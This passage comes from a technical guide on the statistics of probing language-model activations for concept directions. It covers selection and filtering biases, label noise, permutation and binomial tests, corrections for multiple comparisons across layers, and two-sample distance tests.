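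### Keeping only clear cases

Many concepts come in degrees, as when a complaint is mildly annoyed or furious. Researchers often keep only texts from the two ends of the scale because the labels on those texts seem more reliable. Psychologists call this the extreme groups approach. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) gives an early example from 1900, in which Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32.

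Suppose that annoyance follows a bell curve across texts and has a correlation of 0.3 with the activations' projection onto some direction, with each quantity measured in units of its own standard deviation. The researcher needs two classes and could get them by splitting the texts at the median annoyance level. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues describe the median split as a common way to divide a scale into high and low groups.

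With a median split, the average annoyance is +0.80 in the high group and −0.80 in the low group. The mean projections differ by 0.3 × 1.60 = 0.48, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.97, which gives a separation of 0.49 and an AUC of 0.64. If the researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, the average annoyance becomes ±1.27, the separation is 0.79 and the AUC is 0.71. Keeping only the top and bottom tenths raises the AUC to 0.78. The model and the direction are the same in every case. On the middle half of the data, which the researcher discards when keeping the top and bottom quarters, the AUC would be 0.56.

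Preacher and colleagues conclude that standardised measures, such as correlations and separations, are usually too large in extreme groups and shouldn't be used as estimates for the full population. The raw slope isn't inflated in this way. In the example, the projection differs by 0.48 for a difference in annoyance of 1.60, or by 0.76 for a difference of 2.54, and both ratios are 0.30. A researcher who has graded ratings can therefore report the slope and compare it with other studies. There is also a standard correction for correlations, which would bring the correlation of 0.39 in the top and bottom quarters back to 0.30.

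Discarding texts with middling ratings can increase or reduce power, depending on when the researcher does it. If a researcher can use only 100 texts, choosing them from the extremes of a larger rated collection puts the expected slope 4.29 standard errors above zero, compared with 3.14 for 100 texts chosen at random. But if 200 texts already have ratings and activations, using all of them gives 4.45, so dropping the middle 100 slightly reduces power. Turning the ratings into two classes reduces it more, to 3.95 for the top and bottom quarters and 3.49 for a median split of all 200. Keeping only clear cases therefore helps a researcher who uses an ordinary two-class probe, but fitting the ratings directly would be better.

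Preacher and colleagues also question the belief that the extremes are measured more reliably. In their example of a 15-item questionnaire, reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the scale and 0.35 in each outer quarter. It rose to 0.88 when they combined the two outer quarters, but only because combining them increased the true differences between people. They also simulated two measurements of the same 1,000 cases, correlated at 0.90. Only about 76% of the cases in the outer quarters on the first measurement were there again on the second. If a language model rates the texts with similar consistency, about a quarter of the "clear" cases would not be clear on a second rating.

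A direction that separates the extremes may also fail to track the concept in the middle of the range. For example, a direction might separate furious texts from calm ones because furious texts contain insults, yet be unrelated to annoyance among texts without insults. A study that keeps only the extremes can't detect this.

### Choosing texts or features after seeing the results

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines circular analysis, or double dipping, as retrospectively selecting parts of the data by a criterion related to the outcome and then running the statistical test on the same data. The paper's examples include dividing data into subgroups and removing outliers.

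Selecting features before cross-validation is the usual way to demonstrate that filtering can create an apparent signal. Suppose the activations of the 100 training texts are pure noise, with 4,096 independent numbers per text, and the labels are random. A researcher calculates the difference between the class means in every dimension and keeps the 50 dimensions where it is largest. Across all dimensions, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 by chance alone. The 50 largest have an average size of about 0.57 and together produce an apparent separation of 4.0. Five-fold cross-validation of a difference-in-means probe on those 50 dimensions then gives an accuracy of about 96%, but the probe would be right only half the time on new texts.

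Cross-validation doesn't prevent the error, because the researcher chose the 50 dimensions using all 100 texts, including those later held out. Repeating the selection inside every fold, using only that fold's training texts, brings the expected accuracy back to about 50%.

Researchers who classify tumours from gene activity have long had this problem, because they also have thousands of measurements and few samples. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* credits Ambroise and colleagues with identifying it and cites nine publications with the same flaw. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder version, in which researchers build several candidate gene sets from the training samples but choose among them by validation score. The equivalent in a probing study is to pick a layer by its test accuracy and then report that accuracy. *Optimal classifier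 selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* reports a similar and drastic bias from choosing the best of ten classification methods after seeing their error rates.

Discarding texts can be just as circular. Suppose the researchers collect 200 test texts on 20 topics, and the probe is no better than random guessing. They notice that it does well on some topics, decide that the texts on the others were badly written, and keep only the ten topics with the highest scores. The probe will label about 62 of the remaining 100 texts correctly, which is above the running example's threshold of 59.

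Filtering can inflate a probe's score even when nobody intends to cheat. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* points out that researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they no longer remember which came first. People who build text datasets work in much the same way. They fit a probe, read the texts it misclassified and delete those that look odd. This is reasonable if they search equally hard for odd texts among the correctly classified ones, or finish deleting before they fit any probe. Otherwise, the final score needs to come from a fresh test set.

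### Different filters for the two classes

A filter can create a false signal even if it is chosen without looking at the activations. Suppose a researcher collects texts about a concept and keeps only those of above-median length, but doesn't filter the comparison texts. If the two groups originally had the same distribution of lengths, length alone now separates them with an AUC of 0.75. A probe could reach that score by detecting length, whether or not the model represents the concept. Filtering by keyword can create a stronger false signal. If all the positive texts contain the search term and 5% of the negative texts do, a probe that detects only that word has an accuracy of 97.5%.

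Filtering both classes by the same rule doesn't always solve the problem. For example, half the posts in a collection might be angry and 20% might contain swearing, with the two unrelated. Suppose a researcher studies only the posts flagged by a moderation system that catches any post that is angry or contains swearing. All the calm posts in this dataset contain swearing, since the system had no other reason to flag them, but only 20% of the angry ones do. A probe that labeled posts with swearing as calm and the rest as angry would be right about 80% of the angry posts and all of the calm ones. The filter has created a strong negative correlation between anger and swearing that doesn't exist in the full collection.

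More data makes this kind of mistake look more convincing. Because the classes do differ, the probe beats chance by a wider margin as the dataset grows, even on held-out texts from the same collection.

Some researchers design their datasets to limit such differences. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built datasets for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy). They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model rewrite each one with and without the concept. One pair for ambition described someone who aims "to reach a million followers this year" and someone who only needs the followers "to see this". They then used a second prompt to have a model label all the texts again, revising the prompt until the labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 human labels. They discarded every pair whose two texts didn't receive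 opposite labels.

Sharing a template removes many accidental differences between the classes, such as length and sentence structure, and the last filter guarantees that every template appears once in each class. But the two classes came from different generating prompts. If the prompt for ambition tended to produce more numbers or more confident adverbs, those differences would coincide with the label. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels as a control, but shuffling couldn't reveal this problem, because it breaks the label's link to the wording as well as its link to the concept. A better check is to score the probe on texts that people wrote for other purposes.

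### Filters that make the classes harder to separate

Some researchers filter in the opposite direction and remove texts that are too easy. They worry that a classifier can often predict the label from accidental patterns in the wording, such as a word that annotators used more in one class. The best-known method is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), from *WinoGrande* (2019), a large collection of pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense.

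*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a simple filtering method. The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on a language model's activations for a random part of the texts and had it predict the labels of the rest. After 20 repetitions with different random parts, they discarded every text that the classifiers had labelled correctly more than 80% of the times it was held out. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that this kind of filtering has an advantage over methods that target known patterns, because it can remove accidental patterns that nobody had identified in advance.

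AFLite's filtering is useful for building a hard benchmark, but it would ruin a search for a concept direction. Its classifiers are linear probes, and the method treats anything they can detect as an artefact. If the concept itself has a direction, AFLite removes the texts that show it most clearly.

Filtering can reverse the apparent signal as well as hide it. Suppose a concept has a separation of 2 and all 20 classifiers find nearly the right direction. They label 84% of the texts correctly, and because they mostly agree with each other, filtering removes most of those texts. Most of the remaining texts lie on the wrong side of the boundary, so the true direction now scores well below chance. A new probe fitted to these texts could find the reversed direction and appear to succeed. Researchers who use a published dataset should therefore check whether it was filtered in this way, and with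 which model. *WinoGrande* used activations from RoBERTa, an older language model, so the effect on a probe of another model would depend on how similar the two models' activations are.

Matching pairs also lowers the apparent signal, but it does so by removing other differences between the two classes. Suppose that angry posts are longer than calm ones, and that anger contributes 1.0 to the separation and length contributes 1.5 along a perpendicular direction. The total separation is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.8$, with an AUC of 0.90. If the researcher matches every angry post with a calm one of the same length, the separation falls to 1.0 and the AUC to 0.76. The lower figure is a better measure of how well the activations encode anger, though it would underestimate how well a probe could do on ordinary posts, where length is still a useful clue.

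Matching on part of the concept itself, such as the number of insults, removes some of the genuine signal. Matching also drops posts that have no counterpart, and these may be the angriest ones.

### The cost of wrong labels

One common reason for filtering is to get rid of mislabelled texts, so it helps to know how much harm they do. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $h$, independently of everything else, and the classes are equally large. A fraction $1-h$ of the texts labelled positive really are positive, with mean $\mu_+$, and the rest have mean $\mu_-$. The reverse is true of the texts labelled negative. The difference between the observed class means is therefore

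$$\big[(1-h)\mu_+ + h\mu_-\big] - \big[(1-h)\mu_- + h\mu_+\big] = (1-2h)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Labelling errors at rate $h$ multiply the signal by $1-2h$, and when the signal is weak they barely change the noise in the estimate. The effect on the fitted direction is the same as reducing the sample from $n$ texts to $(1-2h)^2 n$. For example, 100 texts with 10% errors are as informative as $0.8^2 \times 100 = 64$ correctly labelled texts, and with 25% errors the equivalent falls to 25.

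Errors in the test labels also lower the score. If a fraction $h$ of the test labels are wrong, a probe with a true accuracy of $a$ has a measured accuracy of $h + (1-2h)a$, so even a perfect probe would score only 90% if 10% of the labels were wrong. For a concept with $s = 2$ and an effective dimension of 1,000, the running example's probe has an expected accuracy of 62%. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, that falls to 60%, and if 10% of the test labels are wrong too, the measured accuracy falls to 58%. Together, these errors reduce the chance of classifying at least 59 of 100 texts correctly from about 75% to about 44%.

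Filtering helps if the errors are concentrated in texts that the researcher can recognise. Suppose 20 of the 100 texts are so ambiguous that half their labels are wrong, and the other 80 are all labelled correctly. The overall error rate is 10%, which makes the full set about as informative as 64 correctly labelled texts. Discarding the ambiguous texts raises this effective sample size to 80. If the errors are instead spread evenly, discarding 20 texts at random lowers it from 64 to 51.

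Filtering out texts whose labels disagree with a fitted probe is a legitimate way to remove bad labels from the training set, but in the test set it just removes the probe's mistakes.

The formula gives too high or too low an estimate when errors follow a pattern. For instance, a model that labels texts might always mistake confidence for ambition, and the probe would then learn partly to detect confidence. If the same model also labelled the test texts, the probe's accuracy could be high even though its direction was wrong. Abdelwahab and colleagues required 90% agreement from their labelling prompt, but that figure doesn't show how much the remaining errors matter. If the errors are random, a 10% error rate would make the 11,854 ambition texts equivalent to about 7,600 correctly labelled ones, which is still plenty, but adding more texts would not correct systematic errors.

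### Which results survive a filter

If labels and activations are unrelated in the full collection, they stay unrelated after any filter that uses only the texts (or their activations) or only the labels or ratings, so a test against chance is still valid. A filter that uses both can create a relation where there was none. For example, it might select angry posts that the moderation system caught, or the ten topics on which the probe did best.

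The size of an effect is less robust to filtering. It carries over to the original population only if a text's chance of passing the filter is unrelated to how strongly the text shows the concept.

| Filter | Test against chance | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling | Valid | Valid |
| Removing uninformative texts without using labels | Valid | Valid for informative texts; the purity formula converts it |
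| Keeping only clear cases by an independent rating | Valid | AUC and separation too high; raw slope valid if the relation is linear |
| Matched pairs | Valid if each pair stays together | Valid with the matched features held constant |
| Different filters for the two classes | May detect only the filter | Not valid |
| Selecting on labels and activations together | Not valid unless repeated within each training fold | Too high |
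| Adversarial filtering on the probed activations | Not valid | Too low, or reversed |

Discarded texts that already have labels can serve as an extra test set with almost no extra work. A large drop in AUC on them is expected if the researcher kept only clear cases. But if the filter was supposed to remove only duplicates and formatting errors, a large drop means that it removed something else.

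## Testing whether a probe beats chance

The running example's threshold of 59 correct answers out of 100 is right only if the researchers fitted one probe and scored it once, on texts they had not used to fit it. Many researchers reuse their texts through cross-validation or try dozens of layers. Both practices raise the chance of a high score when the activations contain no information about the label.

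### One fixed probe and untouched test texts

For a probe that no longer changes, each new text is a separate trial. If the activations carry no information about the label and the classes are the same size, the probe is right with probability 1/2 each time. The binomial test adds up the chances of every result at least as good as the observed one. For $k$ correct answers out of $n$,

$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}$$

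With 100 texts, $p$ is 6.7% for 58 correct answers and 4.4% for 59, so 59 is the lowest score that passes at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because only high scores count as a finding. Smaller test sets need a higher fraction correct, such as 26 out of 40 or 15 out of 20. Because the number of correct answers must be a whole number, the actual false-positive rate is usually below 5%. With 20 texts it is only 2.1%, so the test loses some power.

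For the earlier concept with $s = 2$ in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, where the probe's expected accuracy is 56%, the power is about 31%. The researchers would need a little over 400 test texts to raise the power to 80% without improving the probe.

They can do better with the same texts by testing the AUC, since accuracy ignores how far each text lies from the threshold. For a fixed probe with no signal, the AUC averages 0.5, and its standard deviation is

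$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of test texts in each class. With 50 of each, $\sigma_0$ is 0.058 and the AUC must exceed 0.595. The probe with 56% accuracy passes this test about 43% of the time, and fewer than 300 texts give 80% power.

*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) reports a similar result from simulations with a more flexible classifier, a random forest. It compares tests that use the forest's predicted probabilities with tests that use only whether each prediction was right. For bell-shaped data whose means differed slightly in many coordinates, the tests using probabilities had more power in every setting, for example 63% against 51% in the largest.

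### Why cross-validated scores need a different test

Five-fold cross-validation on 100 texts also produces 100 right or wrong answers, but they are not 100 independent trials. Any two of the five probes share 60 of their 80 training texts. If the shared texts contain a misleading pattern, both probes learn it and make related mistakes. Each text also helps train the probes that label the other folds.

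Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that the variance of a cross-validated score depends on the variance of a single text's error, the covariance of errors within a fold, and the covariance of errors between folds. They prove that no formula applied to the errors can estimate the score's variance without bias for every kind of data. Estimates that ignore the covariances can be far too small.

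Hai and Li measured the size of the problem for linear probes. They ran their whole analysis, including five-fold cross-validation with five different random splits, on generated noise instead of activations. They repeated this 1,000 times for most combinations of dimension, sample size and purity. The average AUC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, but its standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times $\sigma_0$, so 100 cross-validated texts give about as much precision as 58 to 73 independent ones. A test that used $\sigma_0$ without correction had a false-positive rate of 7 to 11% instead of 5%.

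A much larger error came from treating the five random splits as independent experiments, as an earlier version of Hai and Li's analysis did. Averaging five independent scores would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt5$, but every split reused the same texts, so the average varied almost as much as a single score. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ put the threshold only $1.645/\sqrt5 = 0.74$ times $\sigma_0$ above 0.5, and noise exceeded it in 22 to 32% of runs. The rate was 37% in one further setting, where the sampling had duplicated some texts.

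To correct for this, Hai and Li multiplied $\sigma_0$ by 1.4, which lowered the false-positive rate to between 1.7% and 4.1% when there were no duplicates. For 100 texts, this raises the AUC threshold from 0.595 to 0.634. Their noise had 64 or 768 dimensions, so researchers whose activations have 4,096 dimensions should measure their own inflation instead of using 1.4.

Repeated testing also misled researchers who classify brain scans. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes simulated recordings with no signal and 15 blocks of scans per condition. A binomial test with 15 trials rejected chance in none of 1,000 datasets, when it should have rejected it in about 50. Testing each block ten times, each time with a different partner, and counting every test as a trial greatly overstated the significance. The binomial test can therefore be too strict or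 too lenient, depending on how the researcher counts trials.

Cross-validation can still be the best use of scarce texts. Suppose the researchers pool their 200 texts and run five-fold cross-validation, training each probe on 160 texts and scoring all 200. If the spread of the accuracy were inflated by a factor of 1.25, the power to detect the concept above would be about 54%, compared with about a third for a single split into two halves.

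### Why scores can fall far below 50%

A cross-validated probe can do much worse than guessing when there is no signal. One cause is leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one text at a time and trains on the rest. If each class has $m$ texts, the training set always contains $m-1$ texts from the held-out text's class and $m$ from the other.

That small imbalance matters in many dimensions. An average of $k$ pure-noise vectors in $D$ equally noisy dimensions has a squared length of about $D/k$, so the mean of $m-1$ texts lies slightly farther from the centre than the mean of $m$ texts. A difference-in-means probe assigns each text to the nearer mean, which is more often the mean of the wrong class. The held-out text's expected score falls on the wrong side of the threshold by

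$$\frac12\left(\frac{D}{m-1}-\frac{D}{m}\right) = \frac{D}{2m(m-1)}$$

With 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, this shift is 0.84 and the standard deviation is about 13, so the expected accuracy is 47%. With 20 texts, the shift is 22.8 and the standard deviation is about 30, so the probe is right about 23% of the time. Holding out texts in pairs, one from each class, removes this bias.

Matched pairs can have a much stronger effect. If the researcher holds out "He is a doctor" but trains on "She is a doctor", the most similar training text has the opposite label. Suppose there are 50 pairs, the noise in the two texts of a pair has a correlation of 0.9, and the model doesn't represent gender. The paired training text then lowers the held-out text's score by about 74, while ordinary noise moves it by only about 4, so the probe gets practically every text wrong.

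A dataset with balanced topics can produce a milder version of the same effect. For example, a dataset might contain ten statements about Chile, five true and five false, and a researcher might randomly split the dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If eight of the Chile statements land in the training set and five of those are true, both of the test statements must be false. A probe that has learned only which label was more common for Chile would get both wrong. Averaged over all splits that put eight Chile statements in the training set, it would be right about 28% of the time.

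A score of 30% usually comes from a split that separated related texts, and is not evidence that the model represents the concept backwards. Keeping each pair or topic in a single fold fixes this. Hai and Li did so with their sentence pairs, which is one reason their noise runs averaged so close to 0.5.

### The permutation test

In a permutation test, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, so that they are unrelated to the texts, and reruns the analysis each time. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much a score varies by chance, so the researcher doesn't need a formula for that variation.

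1. Write the whole analysis as one procedure that takes activations and labels and returns a single score.
2. Run it with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels, leave the activations as they are, and run the whole procedure again.
4. Repeat the shuffling $m$ times and count the number $b$ of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one.
5. Report $p = (b+1)/(m+1)$.

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is just one more random labelling, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores. The 1 added to $b$ counts the real labelling itself. Without it, a researcher who ran 20 shuffles could report a $p$-value of zero, even though the lowest valid value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

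Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, prove that with 20 shuffles, the power of a test at the 5% level approaches 100% as the dataset grows, for any classifier whose accuracy stays above chance by a fixed amount. In a small study, using only 20 shuffles reduces power, because the real score has to beat the score from every shuffle. If 3% of all possible shuffles would match or beat the real score, it has only a 54% chance of passing. With 1,000 shuffles, the estimated $p$-value would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, and the result would almost certainly pass.

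Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to shuffle labels when there is a single training and test split. In half-permutation, the researcher fits the probe once and shuffles only the test labels. In full permutation, the researcher shuffles all the labels, then refits and rescores the probe. Both control false positives. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016), half-permutation tests whether this particular probe beats chance, while full permutation tests whether the fitting procedure can find any probe that does.

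With cross-validation, only full permutation makes sense, and every step that uses the labels has to be repeated for each shuffle. This includes selecting dimensions, choosing the penalty or layer, and any filtering that uses the labels. In the earlier example, selecting 50 dimensions of pure noise led to a cross-validated accuracy of about 96%. Shuffling the labels only after that selection would give scores near 50%, so the 96% would look highly significant. Repeating the selection for each shuffle would give scores near 96% as well, so the original result would no longer look significant.

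If the score is the training accuracy of a probe without a penalty, the probe fits practically every shuffled labelling perfectly, as it does the real one. Practically all the shuffled scores then tie with the real score, and $p$ is close to 1.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a method for using probes to check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. The method subtracts a baseline estimated from comparison questions, but its permutation test held that estimate fixed instead of recalculating it for each permutation. Across different random splits, the estimate's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. Accounting for this variation raised the $p$-value of the one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

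Nested cross-validation also keeps tuning separate from scoring. An inner round of cross-validation chooses the classifier's settings, and an outer round scores the result on texts that the inner round never used. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) studies this method on random datasets with no difference between the classes. Judging the final score still requires a permutation test, because the outer folds share training texts.

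### Shuffling related texts

Shuffling labels gives a valid test only if every shuffled labelling would be as likely as the real one if the activations were unrelated to the concept. For matched pairs, this means swapping the two labels in each pair with probability one half. For texts on several topics, with both classes in every topic, it means shuffling within each topic. Topic information then helps the probe equally on real and shuffled labels, because each topic keeps its number of positive and negative texts.

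With few pairs, the $p$-value cannot be very small. Reversing every label also reverses the probe's predictions, so the score stays the same. Five pairs therefore have 32 label arrangements but at most 16 different scores, and the smallest possible $p$-value is about 6%. No result from five pairs can pass at the 5% level, however clear the signal. The agent in *Retrieval is Enough* uses 25 pairs per direction, which allows over 16 million scores, so the limit no longer matters.

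Sometimes all the texts in a group share a label. Suppose five people each wrote ten angry texts and five others each wrote ten calm ones. If the researcher assigns the texts to folds at random, a probe that recognises individual writing styles will score close to 100%, because every writer also appears in the training data. Shuffling the labels of individual texts breaks the link between writer and label and gives scores near 50%, so the probe will seem to beat chance by a wide margin even if the model doesn't represent anger.

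The correct procedure is to hold out whole writers and shuffle the labels between writers. With ten writers, five of them labeled angry, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels throughout gives the same score, so there are only 126 different scores and $p$ can't fall below 0.8%. The effective sample may also be smaller than the 100 texts. If the probe gives all ten texts by a writer the same label, its accuracy varies like the result of ten coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent texts.

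### Searching over layers, heads and positions

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so researchers who fit a probe at every layer and report the best one have 32 chances to label at least 59 of the 100 texts correctly by luck. If the scores were independent and there were no signal, at least one layer would reach that score 77% of the time. Each layer also has 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If the researchers fit a probe on each of the 1,024 heads, the best would typically label about 66 texts correctly by luck.

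In Hai and Li's noise data, sets of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 83 to 95% of the time. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, this would happen 71% of the time. The observed figure was higher because cross-validation had already raised each test's false positive rate.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing 32 layers raises the threshold from 59 to 66, and testing 1,024 heads raises it to 70. The higher threshold greatly reduces power. If a single layer holds the concept and its probe has a true accuracy of 60%, raising the threshold to 66 cuts the power from 62% to about 13%. If the true accuracy is 69%, the power falls from 99% to about 78%.

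Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers. The maximum-statistic correction accounts for this correlation. In each round, the researcher shuffles the labels once, runs the analysis at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and records the highest score. After 1,000 rounds, the researcher compares the highest score from the real labels with the 1,000 recorded scores.

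The threshold would stay close to 59 if all 32 layers gave nearly identical scores, and would rise to 66 if their scores were independent. Any layer whose real score exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima counts as a finding, so one test can identify several layers. The method works best when scores at different layers have similar spreads under shuffling. Otherwise, the noisiest layer determines the threshold for every layer, and it is better to first divide each layer's excess over chance by its own standard deviation.

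The search also includes token positions, pooling methods, penalties and any prompt versions that the researchers tried and dropped, so the maximum must cover these too. An alternative that takes less computation is to choose the layer on separate texts, as Said and colleagues did with their topics, then run a single test on the rest. This restores the threshold of 59 correct out of 100 texts, but leaves fewer texts for the test.

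Researchers mapping where a concept appears may accept a few false findings among many. They can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those before it. Hai and Li tested 216 combinations of model, type of bias and purity. Of the 162 that passed their calibrated test, 159 remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and 109 under Bonferroni's correction.

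Correcting for the search keeps the test valid, but the best score still tends to be too high. In two smaller models, Hai and Li found that choosing the best layer instead of the last raised the AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points on mixed texts. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the highest of a dozen noisy scores would tend to exceed the last one even if all the layers were equally good.

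### Testing for a difference without a probe

A researcher can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of activations could have come from the same distribution, without classifying any texts. The simplest version for a concept direction computes the squared distance between the class means over all the texts and compares it with the distances computed after shuffling the class labels.

Suppose $s = 2$, there are 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, and the researcher has 225 texts. By the formula for the length of the difference-in-means direction, the squared distance averages $4D/n = 72.8$ under shuffling and 76.8 with the real labels. The test can usually detect this small gap because so many dimensions contribute that the shuffled distance is very stable, with a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2D}/n = 1.6$. The real distance therefore averages 2.49 standard deviations above the shuffled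 mean. A test at the 5% level requires 1.64, so the power is about 80%.

For weak signals, Kim and colleagues derive the general formulas

$$\text{power (distance)} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{ns^2}{\sqrt{32D}}-1.64\right), \qquad \text{power (accuracy)} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{ns^2}{\sqrt{32\pi D}}-1.64\right)$$

where the accuracy test fits a difference-in-means probe on half of the texts and scores it on the other half. For unequal noise, their formulas contain the same sum of squared variances as the effective dimension, so $D$ has the same meaning here as in the calculation of expected accuracy. In the example, the accuracy test has a power of about 40%. To match the distance test, it needs $\sqrt\pi \approx 1.77$ times as many texts.

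The factor of 1.77 is the product of two smaller factors. Splitting the texts in half contributes $\sqrt2$, because the probe can't learn from the test half. Reducing each test score to right or wrong contributes $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$. Testing the AUC instead brings this second factor close to 1. The usual machine-learning split, with 80% of the texts for training, makes the first factor larger. Kim and colleagues show that an even split gives the most power when the classes are balanced.

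| Test, for $s = 2$ and $D = 4{,}096$ | Power with 225 texts | Texts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means, all texts | about 80% | 225 |
| AUC, half for training and half for testing | about 50% | about 325 |
| Accuracy, half for training and half for testing | about 40% | about 400 |
| Accuracy, 80% for training and 20% for testing | about 30% | about 500 |

In the running example, with 200 texts total, a distance test would detect this concept about 71% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the researchers' accuracy test.

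Matched pairs make the distance test far more sensitive, provided the shuffle swaps labels only within pairs. For the same concept, with 50 pairs and a within-pair correlation of 0.9, the real squared distance is about 20.4. Swapping labels within pairs gives squared distances of about 16.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.4, so the test detects the concept almost every time. Shuffling all 100 labels freely gives squared distances of about 164, because the variation that the pairs share no longer cancels. The real distance is then smaller than all the shuffled ones, so the test misses the concept.

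Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared tests based on accuracy with tests based on the distance between class means in small samples. They simulated 40 cases with 23 measurements each, shifted one class slightly, and ran a permutation test with 300 shuffles. The distance-based tests had more power. Random tie-breaking, used to compensate for accuracy changing in discrete steps, helped the accuracy tests only a little. Repeatedly sampling the test cases with replacement helped more, but the accuracy tests still had less power.

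They then used both tests on brain scans of about 200 people, who each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds, to find which small brain regions respond differently to the two kinds of sound. The distance test identified 1,232 regions. The accuracy test identified 441, including 42 that the distance test missed. Both tests used the same shuffling scheme and the same correction for multiple comparisons, so the distance test probably found more regions because it has more statistical power, although nobody knows which regions truly differ.

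Rosenblatt and colleagues also calculated, from the 2016 version of Kim and colleagues' paper, that accuracy tests need at least 6.3 times as many cases. The 2021 paper's factor of 1.77 supersedes that figure. The newer factor applies to bell-shaped classes with weak signals and a single even split of the data, and a study that uses cross-validation may need fewer extra cases.

The distance test's advantage shrinks when extreme values are common. Kim and colleagues extended their formulas to distributions with heavier tails than a bell curve, and in the most extreme case they cover, the accuracy test needs only about 1.33 times as many texts as the distance test. In *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, a popular test based on distances between individual cases had 94% power on bell-shaped data in the largest setting. On data with extremely heavy tails, its power was 4%, no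 better than chance, while a random forest's accuracy test reached 86%. Language models whose activations have huge values in a few coordinates may cause similar trouble.

Very noisy dimensions also weaken a plain distance test, because it depends on the same $D$. In the earlier toy example with ten loud dimensions, detecting a concept in a quiet dimension with 80% power would take more than 1,100 texts, compared with about 225 after dropping the loud dimensions. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation has a similar effect here, because it stops the loud dimensions from dominating the distance.

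### What the more powerful test does not provide

With 225 texts, the distance test will usually show that the class means differ. But the difference-in-means direction from those texts has an expected cosine of only 0.23 with the true direction, and it classifies new texts with about 59% accuracy. The number of texts needed to detect a difference grows with $\sqrt{D}$, while the number needed to estimate the direction well grows with $D$. For this concept, reaching 80% accuracy takes about 10,000 texts. Kim and colleagues describe conditions under which a two-sample test can detect a difference even though no classifier does noticeably better than guessing.

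A significant distance is therefore a poor reason to use the estimated direction to steer a model or monitor its outputs. Rosenblatt and colleagues make the same exception for clinical diagnosis and for devices controlled by brain signals. In those applications, users need to know how often a particular classifier is right, which only a test of its accuracy can establish. To measure strength without a classifier, researchers can report the cross-fitted separation alongside the $p$-value.

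The distance test also responds to any difference in the means. If the angry texts in a dataset are longer than the calm ones, a powerful test will detect the difference in length sooner than a weak one. Shuffling the labels can't show whether anger or length explains the result, so researchers need control labels or simple text features to tell them apart. The distance test would miss a concept that changes the spread of the activations but not their mean, though a linear probe would also have trouble finding it.

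Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored test when data are scarce and the researcher can predict the kind of difference, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to specify. Searching for a concept direction in a few hundred texts fits the first case, since the hypothesis is that the means differ. It makes sense to run the distance test on all the texts first, then fit a probe for the questions that only a probe can answer. If the distance test finds no significant difference, the concept may still be present, and ruling out an effect of a stated size requires an equivalence test.

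## Experiments that vary the number of examples

If the accuracy formula is right, a probe for a fixed concept should improve quickly with the first texts, then level off near the best accuracy that the concept's strength allows. Several studies have checked this by refitting probes on datasets of different sizes. An early study examined how many texts it takes to tell two probes apart, which is usually harder than telling one probe from chance.

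### How many texts it takes to compare two probes

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets ranged from a few hundred texts to more than 100,000, and that there was no quantitative method for choosing their size. They took tasks from SentEval, a collection of sentence classification problems, such as identifying a sentence's tense or detecting whether two of its words had been swapped. They drew training sets of 128 to 32,768 texts per class, where the task had enough, and made each test set a quarter the size of its training set.

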